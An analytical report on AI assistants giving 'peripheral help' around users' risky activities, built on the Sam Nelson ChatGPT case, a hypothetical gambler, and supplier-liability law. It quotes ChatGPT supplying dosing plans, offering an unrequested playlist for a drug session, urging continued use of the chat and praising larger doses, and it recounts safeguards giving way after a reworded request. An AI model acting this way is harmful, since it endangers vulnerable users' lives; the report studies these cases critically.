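# Peripheral help: when an AI assistant supports the surroundings of a user's risky activity

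## What peripheral help is

Peripheral help is help with the things that surround a dangerous activity rather than the activity itself. It has become an issue for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude because people bring them almost every part of their lives, including the parts that do them harm. Someone who drinks heavily every weekend may never ask an assistant how much to drink, but may well ask for music, a reminder, an easy breakfast for the morning after or a ride home. An assistant would help anyone with these requests, but a problem arises when the conversation shows that they are for a weekend of heavy drinking.

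In this report, a risky activity is something the user does, such as heavy drug use, ruinous gambling or extreme fasting, that carries a serious chance of harm, mainly to the user. A gambler's family may suffer too, but the term excludes fraud, violence and anything else whose purpose is to hurt another person, where an assistant has a much simpler reason to stop helping. Core help is help with the dangerous act itself, such as advice on a dose, a method, which bet to place, or how to hide the activity from a doctor. Peripheral help is help with the rest of the occasion, and each piece of it would be harmless if requested on its own.

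Peripheral help is more than a collection of harmless favours because the requests, read together, reveal a pattern of repeated risky activity that can't be found in any single message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which is mostly about violence, acknowledges that one message can look innocent while a long conversation, or several conversations, suggest something worse. A user can also receive core and peripheral help together, as Sam Nelson did. Over eighteen months, the Californian teenager asked ChatGPT how to take drugs, recover from them and plan further binges, according to Longreads' *A Calif. Teen Trusted ChatGPT for Drug Advice* (2026).

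### Four kinds

Ambience is help with mood and setting, such as choosing lighting, decorations, a background film or a playlist for a dinner party.

Scheduling sets a regular time for an activity, as when someone asks for a recurring calendar entry for Tuesday football. A fixed slot is useful because the person doesn't have to decide again each time, and for the same reason it can matter when the activity is a bad one.

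Recovery planning deals with what happens after the activity. A traveller who lands at six in the morning after a night flight might ask when to nap, eat and get outside that day to be fit for work on Monday.

Logistics covers the movement of people and things, such as a taxi home from a concert. It mostly takes effort out of an occasion.

### Where the line moves

A rough way to tell peripheral from core help is to replace the risky activity with a harmless one and see whether the request still makes sense. Suggesting a playlist for a night of high-stakes poker is peripheral help, because the same playlist would work for an evening of ironing. A question about a drug dose makes no sense without the drug, so answering it is core help.

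The test is worth applying to each request, because the four kinds alone do not determine whether help is peripheral. For example, a recovery plan for the day after a binge is peripheral if it consists of water, food and sleep. If it also names a drug to ease the discomfort, it is core help, because the assistant is now advising a person to take a substance, quite possibly while other substances are still in the body.

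Scheduling can be direct help with a risky activity rather than peripheral help. For Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), a test user talked about coming off antidepressants with companion chatbots, products that play a character and keep the user company. The chatbots discouraged abrupt stopping at first. Two of the characters later supplied personalised plans for tapering off, and one encouraged the user to follow its advice instead of the doctor's. A taper plan looks like a training calendar, but stopping a medicine on a schedule that no doctor has checked is itself the dangerous act.

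The word "plan" generally warrants suspicion because what looks like scheduling can be core help, as it was in one study of ChatGPT. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reported that researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as vulnerable teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour but then wrote detailed, personal plans for drug use or calorie-restricted diets.

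A model and its developer can draw the line between core and peripheral help in different places. The 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report Anthropic published with the models, describes such a case. When asked for an injection dose, the model declined to give one but described in some detail how to make an injection safer. The evaluation flagged responses like this for their procedural detail, though many of them actively discouraged drug use, and Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative. By the definitions above, the safer-injection advice is core help with a protective aim, because instructions for injecting are about as close to the act as help can get. One could still defend the model on the grounds that it withheld the dose and offered advice meant to protect the user. Whether an assistant should sometimes give core help of this sort is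 a separate question from how it should handle peripheral requests, such as those for playlists.

### Protective and deepening help

Peripheral help can do good or harm. Protective help lowers the danger of an occasion that will happen anyway. Deepening help makes the next occasion more likely, longer or more attractive.

The same help can protect a user in the short term and deepen the risky activity, mostly later on. A ride home keeps a drunk person from driving, but it also removes one of the better reasons to stop after two drinks. Anthropic's reviewers found a similar problem in conversations about disordered eating. When users described restricting their food, the model still tended to calculate figures such as calorie estimates, most often to try to persuade them to eat more. The reviewers still had a reason to dislike these figures, because a person with an eating disorder can turn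 an estimate of daily needs into a benchmark. Calorie figures are closer to the risky activity itself than a taxi is, but they too can both protect the user and deepen the risk.

This distinction has two complications. First, the assistant cannot observe whether an activity "will happen anyway." If the drinker would have stayed home without a ride, then the ride made the outing possible rather than making an inevitable one safer. Second, some peripheral help probably neither makes an activity safer nor makes it possible. A person may drink just as much and as often with a playlist as without one. How often this is the case is an empirical question.

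### An invented example: Dana

Dana is not a real person. She is an adult who gambles online every Friday night, legally, and she has told her assistant that she missed this month's rent. In the same conversation she asks for four things:

- a playlist and a lighting scheme for the Friday session;
- a weekly block in her calendar to keep the evening free;
- a Saturday routine to recover from the lost sleep;
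- a food delivery, timed so that she need not leave the screen.

There is one request of each kind, and none concerns a bet. If the occasion were a film night instead of gambling, all four requests would be unremarkable.

Some of these requests are harder to judge than others. The calendar block looks the most like deepening help because it turns a habit into an appointment, although a block that ends firmly at eleven might shorten the session. The food delivery gets Dana a meal, but it may also remove her only break, and her stated reason, that she need not leave the screen, makes an ordinary order more concerning. The Saturday routine is good for her health but also makes Friday easier to repeat. It would become core help if she asked to include an hour for winning back her losses. The playlist and the lights may make the evening more pleasant, or they may change nothing.

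What Dana has disclosed strongly suggests that the Fridays are costing her more than she can afford, but it doesn't establish that she has a gambling disorder. PolitiFact's 2026 guide for people worried about someone's betting lists several signs of the disorder, including trying to get even, constantly looking at betting apps, and lying to conceal gambling or money problems. Dana hasn't mentioned trying to get even, and she volunteered that she had missed the rent, which may have happened because her employer paid her late. A sensible account of what the assistant should do can't depend on a diagnosis it doesn't have.

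### What an assistant can know and do

In the example, Dana told the assistant everything in one conversation, but a model may not use a fact even when it is in the conversation. In September 2025, a CNET journalist asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for sports betting advice, then posted a question that referred to a gambling problem, then asked for betting advice again. Both chatbots gave it without acknowledging the question in between, according to the summary in Freeman News, a Tulane University publication. Yumei He, a management scientist at Tulane, suggested that the models had probably given the first prompt more weight than the second. Those models are now old, and betting tips are core help, but the events happened in nearly the same order as in Dana's conversation.

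What an assistant knows from earlier conversations depends on stored memory, which is less complete than users may suppose. With memory on, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, but it does not keep every detail or search the whole history for every answer, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can also turn memory off. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude's memory is on by default for individual subscribers but leaves out topics such as health or beliefs unless the user opts in. So if Dana mentions the rent in March and asks for a playlist in May, the assistant may see only the playlist request.

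OpenAI has a separate feature for serious danger. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier warning signs that a later conversation can use for a limited time. When OpenAI announced them in May 2026, they covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and the company named biology and cybersecurity as areas it might add. They did not cover gambling, so a safety summary would not carry Dana's missed rent from one chat to the next.

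An assistant also works under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation with its model and that the user may never see. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the one in its own apps as supplying up-to-date information and encouraging certain behaviours. Other businesses that build on a model write their own, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls these businesses operators. Dana could use the same model in a general chat app, a debt charity's helpline or a betting site, and its instructions could be different in each.

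A refusal is a reply in which the assistant declines to do what the user asked, though it can be partial. The assistant might decline one of four items, or help with all four but express concern about the rent. An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request, which developers count as an error because it deprives honest users of help. Developers measure both kinds of error with single-turn tests, which assess the reply to one message, and multi-turn tests, which assess the assistant's conduct over a whole conversation.

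Anthropic's system card shows that a model's safety results can depend heavily on the system prompt and the type of test. In single-turn tests without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused no benign ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own app, it gave a harmless reply to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of benign ones. The prompt made a larger difference in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, where the model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of them without the prompt and in 94% with it.

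Dana's case shows that whether a refusal counts as over-refusal can depend on what "harmless" describes. If the assistant declines to choose her playlist, that is a plain over-refusal when "harmless" describes the request alone, and a tester should mark it down, but the refusal may be correct when the word describes the request together with the Fridays and the rent. A tester cannot score the reply until someone decides which meaning to use, and the dispute over peripheral help is mostly about that decision.

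### Four views

People can agree on every fact about Dana and still want different things from her assistant. There are four main positions:

- On the request-by-request view, an assistant should normally meet a harmless request, whatever surrounds it.
- On the complicity view, anyone who knowingly helps around an activity becomes a participant in it.
- On the harm-reduction view, the thing to ask is whether the help makes the activity less dangerous, and the person need not stop in order to receive it.
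- On the relationship view, the main danger is the assistant's role as an approving companion, more than any single item of help.

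## Sam Nelson and ChatGPT: eighteen months of help around drug use

A few weeks after Sam Nelson died, his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, opened his computer to look for his friends' contact details and found a ChatGPT conversation about drugs. She later gave the logs of his chats to SFGATE, a San Francisco news site, which published its account in January 2026. Four months later, she and her husband filed a lawsuit in which they make larger claims, some of which do not match the logs.

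Nelson studied psychology at the University of California, Merced, got good grades and had plenty of friends. He was also anxious and depressed, and was using drugs heavily to self-medicate. When he asked ChatGPT about drugs, he already relied on it for almost everything else, including homework, computer trouble, questions about religion and tattoos, and an argument with a friend.

### From refusal to coaching

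On 19 November 2023 Nelson, then 18, asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a plant-based painkiller sold widely in American shops, would give him a strong high. He said he could find little information online and wanted to be sure he didn't overdose. ChatGPT refused within four seconds and told him to consult a health professional. "Hopefully I don't overdose then," he replied, and closed the tab.

He had asked for core help, so most people would expect a cautious assistant to refuse. But the refusal may not have made him safer, since he left with the same intention and without the safety information he said he wanted.

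Over the next eighteen months, ChatGPT began giving him specific doses for illegal substances, advising him on recovering from them and helping him plan further binges, all of which OpenAI's rules forbade, according to SFGATE. In one chat it wrote "Hell yes" and proposed going "full trippy mode", then recommended that he take more of a drug to strengthen the hallucinations.

Nelson pushed for some of this. In December 2024 he demanded "actual numerical answers" to a question about lethal amounts. In February 2025 he asked whether he could safely combine a sedative with cannabis, and ChatGPT replied sternly that he could not. After a short exchange in which he softened his wording, it gave him detailed advice on how to combine them.

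The replies may have changed because the model did. The 2023 refusal came from an older version of ChatGPT than the one Nelson was using by the end. OpenAI released the later version in 2024, and it had scored badly on the company's own test of health conversations (32% on realistic ones and 0% on hard ones). The length of the conversations may also have contributed, since OpenAI conceded in an August 2025 blog post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. Stored memory is another possible cause. Nelson's stored history was full by the time he died, and SFGATE concluded that his earlier chats were heavily shaping the later answers.

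The logs don't let us distinguish between these explanations, but they do show limits to them. The February exchange was short, so the safeguards could fail without a long conversation. The replies also softened over the course of 17 May 2025 (described below), which a change of model between 2023 and 2024 can't explain.

### A playlist, company and praise

One long conversation bears more directly on peripheral help than the others. Nelson was taking a large amount of an over-the-counter medicine to get high and asked ChatGPT to help. It wrote him a full dosing regimen, matched to how intoxicated he wanted to be, and told him the plan would "minimize nausea, anxiety, and bad vibes." Later it offered him a playlist for the occasion, with songs by Travis Scott and other psychedelic rap. At one point it wrote that it wanted to help him tune the experience for "maximum out-of-body dissociation."

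The playlist is background music, and the same songs would suit a long drive. The case is harder than a simple music request because ChatGPT had just written the dosing plan, so there was no doubt what the music was for, and because it seems to have offered the playlist without being asked. Even if an assistant should normally meet harmless requests, it doesn't follow that it should offer harmless extras for a drug session unprompted.

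As the drug took hold, Nelson wrote that he would probably keep texting, since he had "kinda gotten stuck in a loop" of asking ChatGPT things. It answered, "I'm here for it, so keep texting away." This encouraged him to continue a pattern he had said he was stuck in. A teenager who is alone and heavily intoxicated may still be better off talking to a chatbot than to nobody, particularly if it will recommend an ambulance when he needs one.

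Nearly ten hours into the session, he said he might take more of the drug next time. ChatGPT called this "a really solid and smart takeaway" and credited him with "good harm reduction instincts." It restated the larger amount as a rational plan and told him, "You're doing this right." ChatGPT presented the increase as a way to reduce risk, although the plan's one cautious element was that he apparently meant to take the drug on its own.

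This is the clearest example in the logs of ChatGPT helping Nelson prepare for his next drug use. He was still coming down from one session when ChatGPT approved the plan for another.

### The emergency of 17 May 2025

Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend used his ChatGPT account to ask about a possible overdose. The friend wrote that Nelson had taken an enormous quantity of a prescription sedative the night before and that his head now hurt too much for him to type. ChatGPT replied that this was "a life-threatening medical emergency" and urged him to get help. SFGATE called the reply a textbook example of good advice, which seems right.

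The conversation then went on for ten hours. ChatGPT kept warning that the amounts were dangerous, but it also advised Nelson on how to strengthen the sedative's effect and told him the drug could ease nausea from kratom. Hours in, apparently after taking both, he asked whether the combination could blur his vision. He said he didn't want to hear about the medical dangers, adding, "I don't want to worry."

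ChatGPT told Nelson, accurately, that the drugs might be depressing his central nervous system, but also that what he felt was normal and would probably wear off. It never mentioned that blurred vision could be an early stage of a fatal overdose. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer the question without discussing the dangers, and would have told Nelson that his worry was justified.

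Nelson survived, so the prediction was correct. It was still a bad answer, because neither he nor ChatGPT could have known it would be correct. A tester who read only the first reply of the day would have passed the model without learning what happened in the hours that followed.

### The last conversation

That month Nelson told his mother about his struggles with alcohol. On 30 May they visited a clinic, where he had a health screening and got a number to call to make an appointment with a psychiatrist. He stayed up late that night playing video games.

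Shortly after midnight he told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom, and at 12:21 he asked whether a little of the sedative would relieve his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him to take the sedative only if he had not taken other depressants, such as alcohol, and then named an amount. It also suggested sipping cold lemon water and lying down propped up, and it offered to "troubleshoot further" if he was still nauseous in an hour, mentioning another drug he might add.

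He had been drinking. His mother found him in his bedroom early the next afternoon, not breathing, and paramedics could not revive him. The toxicology report identified a fatal combination of alcohol, the sedative and kratom, which had probably slowed his nervous system until he asphyxiated. He may also have taken a stronger relative of kratom, which he had asked about at the start of the conversation.

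ChatGPT made its advice depend on whether Nelson had been drinking, but nothing in the published exchange shows that it asked him. Smolin criticizes chatbots for failing to ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires. He also said he would never recommend any amount of another depressant to someone using kratom, so in his view the advice was wrong even for someone who hadn't been drinking.

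### Sorting the replies

The table sorts the main replies by the kind of help they gave. Some labels are debatable because a single reply could do more than one thing.

| Reply | Kind of help | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts and dosing plans | Core | They concern the act of taking the drug |
| Playlist for the session | Deepening, if it had any effect | It could make the occasion more attractive |
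| "Keep texting away" | Deepening, perhaps also protective | It prolonged the exchange, but also kept him in contact |
| Praise for the next plan | Deepening and core | It encouraged a return and endorsed an amount |
| Urging emergency care on 17 May | Protective | It directed him to treatment |
| Reassurance about blurred vision | Core | It judged the effects of the drugs for him |
| Water and rest on the last night | Protective | Ordinary care for a sick person |
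| Sedative for nausea on the last night | Core | It named a drug and an amount |

Most of the alarming material here is core help. The other help consisted of some music, some company, a good deal of approval and a few pieces of sensible advice. ChatGPT often gave the protective help in the same conversation as the core help, and on the last night in the same message.

### What the parents allege

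In January 2026 Turner-Scott, an attorney, told SFGATE that she didn't have the energy to sue. On 12 May she and Angus Scott, Nelson's stepfather, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). They also invoke a California provision that bars AI systems from appearing to give advice from a licensed medical professional. They want damages and an order requiring OpenAI to pause its health-care products.

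The suit centers on dosing advice, but the parents also complain about what accompanied it. In passages quoted by Bloomberg Law, they allege that the model sprinkled its replies with emojis and "asked whether it could create playlists for him to set his mood" while pushing increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* quotes their claim that ChatGPT "gamified the pursuit of getting high" to keep their son engaged. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI deliberately removed safety measures to maximise engagement.

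The logs support part of this. ChatGPT invited Nelson to keep texting, offered extras and ended its last reply with an offer of further help. But the logs can't show why OpenAI built a product that behaved this way. Evidence about that would have to come from the company's own documents and staff.

The allegation about memory matters more for peripheral help. According to ABA Journal, the parents claim that ChatGPT stored background on their son's substance abuse and used it as context for later replies. If so, the model had access to the pattern even when a particular message didn't reveal it, unlike an assistant that sees only a request for a playlist. But the model may not have used that information well. In the CNET journalist's test with betting advice, two chatbots ignored a gambling problem mentioned in the same conversation.

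Two of the organisations representing the parents, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, had already made the suit's claims about memory and engagement in a 2025 petition on behalf of other ChatGPT users. In it, they alleged that persistent memory, displays of empathy and round-the-clock availability fostered dependence. The claims are therefore partly a general theory about ChatGPT, and a court would have to decide how well Nelson's own conversations support it.

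### Where allegation and record part

The most important disagreement is over whether Nelson did what ChatGPT told him. The parents' lawyers write in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that he died "after he followed medical advice from ChatGPT." SFGATE reported that he did not follow it, because ChatGPT had told him to take the sedative only if he had avoided alcohol. The parents would presumably reply that a condition is a poor safeguard when the message goes on to name an amount. That reply has some merit, but saying that he followed the advice still oversimplifies what happened.

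The lawyers' account of ChatGPT's warnings also differs from the logs. Matthew Bergman, one of the lawyers, said that ChatGPT recommended the combination without even a basic warning that it could be fatal. In the log, ChatGPT called the combination "dangerous", which is weaker than "fatal", so both can be true. Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reports that the parents make a narrower claim in their complaint, that ChatGPT never told Nelson the mix could kill him. Turner-Scott's statement that ChatGPT "did not actively encourage him to seek help" fits the last night, but not the first reply of 17 May.

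In statements to the press, OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and stressed that Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company told CBS News for *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* that today's safeguards "identify distress, safely handle harmful requests and guide users to real-world help." OpenAI does not dispute the logs in these statements. Retiring the model may well protect current users, but it does not change whether the old version was defective when Nelson used it.

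### Where the case stands

In February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve other suits over ChatGPT (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). Coordination puts cases that share questions of fact and law before a single judge. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). On 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

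The February order does not cover the suit by Nelson's parents because they filed it three months later. The suit could still join the group, but press reports up to early December 2026 mention neither that nor any ruling in the case.

Turner-Scott has testified to Congress that ChatGPT assured her son the combination was safe, according to Mathrubhumi's *ChatGPT Blamed for Student's Death After AI Drug Mixing Advice* (2026). She also asked who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026). Her testimony matches the reassurance of 17 May more closely than the last conversation, in which ChatGPT gave both a warning and an amount.

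### The suit over Bowen Wan

In a suit from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a Chinese national with epilepsy who died in February, allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to stop her medication (Hill, 2026, *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication*). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that it designed a tapering schedule for the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. If that is true, the schedule was itself dangerous, which makes it core help, like the companion chatbots' plans for coming off antidepressants. Nobody needs a theory of peripheral help to object to it. The objection to Nelson's playlist, by contrast, depends entirely on what was going on around it.

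### What the case cannot show

The Nelson logs are poor evidence of what peripheral help does by itself. ChatGPT gave Nelson dosing advice as well as music and approval, so any effect of the music can't be separated from the effect of that advice. Better evidence would come from a case in which an assistant refused all the core requests but kept supplying playlists and recovery plans.

We also cannot know what Nelson would have done without ChatGPT. His mother accepts that taking the drugs was his choice, but she believes that the chatbot contributed to his death by encouraging him and giving him a false sense of security. ChatGPT's praise for his next session makes this quite plausible. But he was already asking about a strong high in his first reported drug question, which ChatGPT refused to answer. Without a chatbot, he might have turned to internet forums, where he could have found similar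 advice, and perhaps no one would have told his friend that he needed a doctor.

Nelson's drug use and his reliance on ChatGPT both grew over the eighteen months, so the timing doesn't show the cause either. The chatbot may have led him to use more drugs, heavier drug use may have given him more to ask about, or his anxiety and depression may have increased both.

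## The view that harmless requests should be met

If ChatGPT had refused to suggest any dose or plan to Sam Nelson and had only made him a playlist, it isn't obvious that it would have done anything wrong. The request-by-request view holds that an assistant should normally meet harmless requests. It rests on the arguments that people who supply ordinary goods and services are not usually to blame for what their customers do with them, and that adults are entitled to take risks with their own lives.

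### Suppliers who know

American judges have been considering the first argument for most of a century, because sellers often know what a customer intends to do.

In 1937 and 1938, illegal distillers ran about twenty-two stills around Utica, New York. Joseph Falcone, a sugar wholesaler, bought 8,600 hundred-pound bags of sugar in about six months and sold them to grocers who supplied the stills. He sold far more sugar while the stills were running than before or after. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Second Circuit assumed that he knew where the sugar was going but still reversed his conspiracy conviction. It held that a seller who knew of the buyer's venture also had to "make it his own" to be guilty of conspiracy.

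In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the result for a much narrower reason. Justice Stone wrote that people who don't know of a conspiracy cannot be members of it. He left open whether knowingly supplying a criminal could ever be enough by itself. Three years later, the Court rejected a drug company's argument that *Falcone* had settled that question in the seller's favour.

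The U.S. Supreme Court's *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943) concerned a company that sold morphine by mail to a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. By late 1939 it was sending him enough for 400 average doses a day. According to the Court, federal officials had warned the company in 1936 that convicted doctors were using it as a source. It stopped listing its largest quantities but kept selling smaller lots at attractive discounts. It answered one of the doctor's orders with a red sticker suggesting that he anticipate his future needs, and he ordered again three days later.

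The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction and gave two reasons for treating morphine differently from sugar. Morphine is a restricted drug with a small legal market, so a seller can infer a good deal about the buyer from a huge order, whereas a large order for sugar might come from a jam factory. The company had also worked to increase the doctor's purchases. In a footnote, the Court accepted that a seller might have "fairly broad latitude" to keep supplying a customer he knew to be a wrongdoer, provided he did not encourage the purchases.

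A playlist resembles sugar much more than morphine. But the red sticker is uncomfortably like some of what ChatGPT did for Nelson, when it apparently offered him music he hadn't asked for and urged him to keep texting. The request-by-request view applies only to help the user asks for, so it doesn't justify an assistant offering unrequested help or encouraging further use.

### The answering service

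The most useful case here concerns Louis Lauria, who ran a telephone answering service in California. Nine or ten of his customers were prostitutes. He knew one of them was paying for 500 calls a month, and he knew what she did for a living because he had been her client. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," he told the police. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution.

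In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Lauria*, decided in 1967, the judges had no trouble finding that Lauria knew how these customers used his service. They upheld the dismissal of the charge anyway, because the prosecution also had to show that he intended to further the prostitution. They set out three situations in which a court may infer that intent from knowledge:

- The supplier has a stake in the venture, as when a landlord charges a prostitute a grossly inflated rent.
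- The goods or services have no legitimate use, as with marked cards.
- The volume of business is grossly disproportionate to any legitimate demand, or illegal use accounts for a high proportion of the supplier's sales.

None of these applied to Lauria. He charged his usual rates, nurses and nightclub entertainers had honest reasons to want the same service, and nobody showed that he did an unusual amount of business with prostitutes.

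The judges added, however, that knowledge alone might be enough for a serious crime, as when the operator of an answering service knows that customers are using it to collect ransom or distribute heroin. For misdemeanours such as prostitution, they thought the benefits of suppression might not be worth the disruption caused by "amateur law enforcement and private officiousness."

On the same day, the California Court of Appeal also considered *People v. Roy*, the case of Theresa Roy, who ran a similar service. Roy had advised a new customer, who was actually an undercover policewoman, to check her clients' references and not to be greedy. She later put the woman in touch with a prostitute who had clients to spare. Two of the three judges reinstated the charge because of this introduction, and the advice alone would not have been enough. The dissenting judge saw no evidence that Roy had agreed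 on anything with the prostitute.

The court was fairly relaxed about Roy's advice, which was in effect protective help, but much less relaxed about her finding customers for someone. The majority accepted that she may have acted purely out of loyalty to her own customers, not for profit, but held that this was no excuse. The same defence would be no better coming from an AI assistant trained to be helpful.

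### Platforms and terrorists

In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of the terrorist group ISIS. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding the attack, because the companies knew that ISIS was using their platforms. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). It described the companies' relationship with ISIS as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", the same as their relationship with a billion other users. The Court also observed that mobile phone companies do not normally aid and abet the drug deals that people arrange by phone.

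The same court has since reached similar results for gun makers and an internet provider. According to Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025), the justices held that merchants are not liable for every criminal misuse of their goods, even if they know some misuse will occur. The internet provider's case, decided in 2026, concerned music piracy. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the rule that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement," meaning that it encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. The law firm Knobbe Martens, in *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, thinks the decision could affect generative AI services.

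These cases seem to favor Dana's assistant. Most of the suppliers escaped liability even though they were helping, or allegedly helping, people who broke the law, and Dana gambles legally. If a wholesaler can knowingly sell sugar that ends up with bootleggers, it would be strange to condemn an assistant for choosing songs to go with a lawful bet.

But the judges were deciding whom to punish or make pay damages, and they rightly demanded a lot before doing either. A supplier can treat a customer badly without being an accomplice to anything. The cases do show that serving people whose plans one knows and dislikes is a normal part of commercial life, and that anyone who wants to make an exception for assistants has to say how they differ. The next section covers the moral theories on which knowing help can be wrong even when the helper isn't legally liable.

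### Lauria's tests applied to an assistant

Whether the company behind an assistant has a stake in a risky activity depends mainly on how it earns its money. A developer that charges Dana a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from her Friday gambling. If a betting site runs the same model under its own system prompt, the site earns more when she plays longer, and its assistant's offer of mood lighting starts to resemble the landlord's inflated rent. A general assistant whose developer profits from the time people spend with it is a harder case. Nelson's parents allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT for engagement. If they are right, the company had an interest in long sessions, though not in drug use as such, and *Lauria* does not make clear whether such an indirect interest counts as a stake.

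Legitimate use seems easy to show, because playlists, calendars, sleep routines and meals all have plenty of legitimate uses. But courts usually ask about a kind of product, while an assistant makes each item to order. *Lauria* mentions a closer case, from England in 1763, in which an attorney drew up papers transferring a girl's apprenticeship to Sir Francis Delaval, supposedly so that she could study music. Drafting such papers was ordinary legal work, but these could not have had an innocent purpose, because Delaval had no means of teaching music. The attorney must have known this, and Lord Mansfield upheld the charge against him too. A request to Dana's assistant would fail in the same way if the only sensible explanation for it were a further bet, as with setting aside an hour for winning back her losses, but none of her four requests is like that.

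An assistant differs from a shop most in volume. One person's gambling is negligible next to the developer's whole business, but it can be revealing when compared with that person's own needs, the comparison that exposed the South Carolina doctor. An assistant can infer very little if Dana asks for four things around her gambling in a month of recipes and work emails, but rather more if nearly everything she asks for supports another session. Joseph Falcone could at least notice his sugar sales rising and falling with the stills, while an assistant with memory could notice changes in a single customer's life.

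The exception for serious crimes has no exact counterpart here, since Dana isn't committing a crime, but the reasoning carries over reasonably well. The more serious the likely harm, the less an assistant should need beyond knowledge of the risk before it stops helping. Someone who is fasting to the point of collapse and wants a film list to get through day nine is in more danger than Dana, and a defender of the request-by-request view can treat the two differently while keeping the word "normally."

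### Neutral acts in German law

German lawyers discuss the same problem under the heading of neutral acts. The German Criminal Code punishes anyone who intentionally helps another person commit an intentional crime. Read literally, the provision covers a shopkeeper who sells a screwdriver to a man he knows to be a burglar. Many German scholars think that is too broad, but they disagree about how to narrow it.

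Günther Jakobs judged a contribution by the social meaning of the transaction. In his view, a baker who sells a customer a bread roll is only selling bread. If the customer then poisons a guest with it, that is the customer's doing, even if the baker knew of the plan. Claus Roxin gave knowledge more weight. He held that someone who knows of the crime is guilty of aiding it if the contribution makes sense only in relation to the crime, but not if it is useful to the recipient in its own right.

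In 2000 the Federal Court of Justice took a position close to Roxin's in a case about a bank's help with anonymous transfers abroad that customers were using to evade tax. If a customer's conduct aims solely at a crime and the helper knows this, the help loses its everyday character. If the helper only thinks a crime is possible, the help normally remains lawful, unless the risk is so high that the helper has effectively taken up the customer's cause.

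Jakobs's approach would permit all four of Dana's requests. That breadth is its attraction but also the main reason to distrust it, since the baker who knows about the poison should surely refuse to sell the roll. Roxin's approach draws finer distinctions. A meal is useful to Dana whether or not she gambles, but timing it so that she doesn't have to leave the screen is useful only for the gambling. An assistant could therefore order the food without hesitation and still have a reason to ask about the timing.

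Strictly speaking, German law would not reach these questions, because there is no crime for the assistant to aid. In a 1984 case, a man had bought syringes for a friend who wanted to inject heroin, and the friend died. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the man's conviction for negligent killing, reasoning that the friend had knowingly and responsibly endangered himself. The judges made an exception for a helper who understands the danger better than the person taking the risk. That exception should worry the developer of a model that can provide pharmacological information its users lack. It has less force for a playlist, because the assistant has no information about the playlist that Dana lacks.

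### The user's own choice

The syringe case rests on the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill defended in *On Liberty* (1859). Under this principle, society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Others may argue, plead and warn, but the decision remains the person's own.

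Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, worked out the exceptions in *Harm to Self* (1986). He rejected hard paternalism, which would protect competent adults from their own free choices. He defended soft paternalism, which would interfere with a dangerous choice only when it is not voluntary enough to count as the person's own, or just long enough to find out whether it is. Ignorance, coercion, drugs, strong emotion and mental illness can all make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg did not require choices to be perfectly voluntary, since nobody's are, but he held that the greater and more permanent the possible harm, the more voluntary a choice has to be before others must leave it alone.

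A mountaineer about to attempt a dangerous peak asks an assistant for a packing list, an alarm for a two o'clock start, music for the drive and a recovery plan for the week after. Any assistant would help. It might mention the weather, but it wouldn't ask whether he should be climbing, even though he is risking his life and Dana, as far as anyone knows, is risking only her money.

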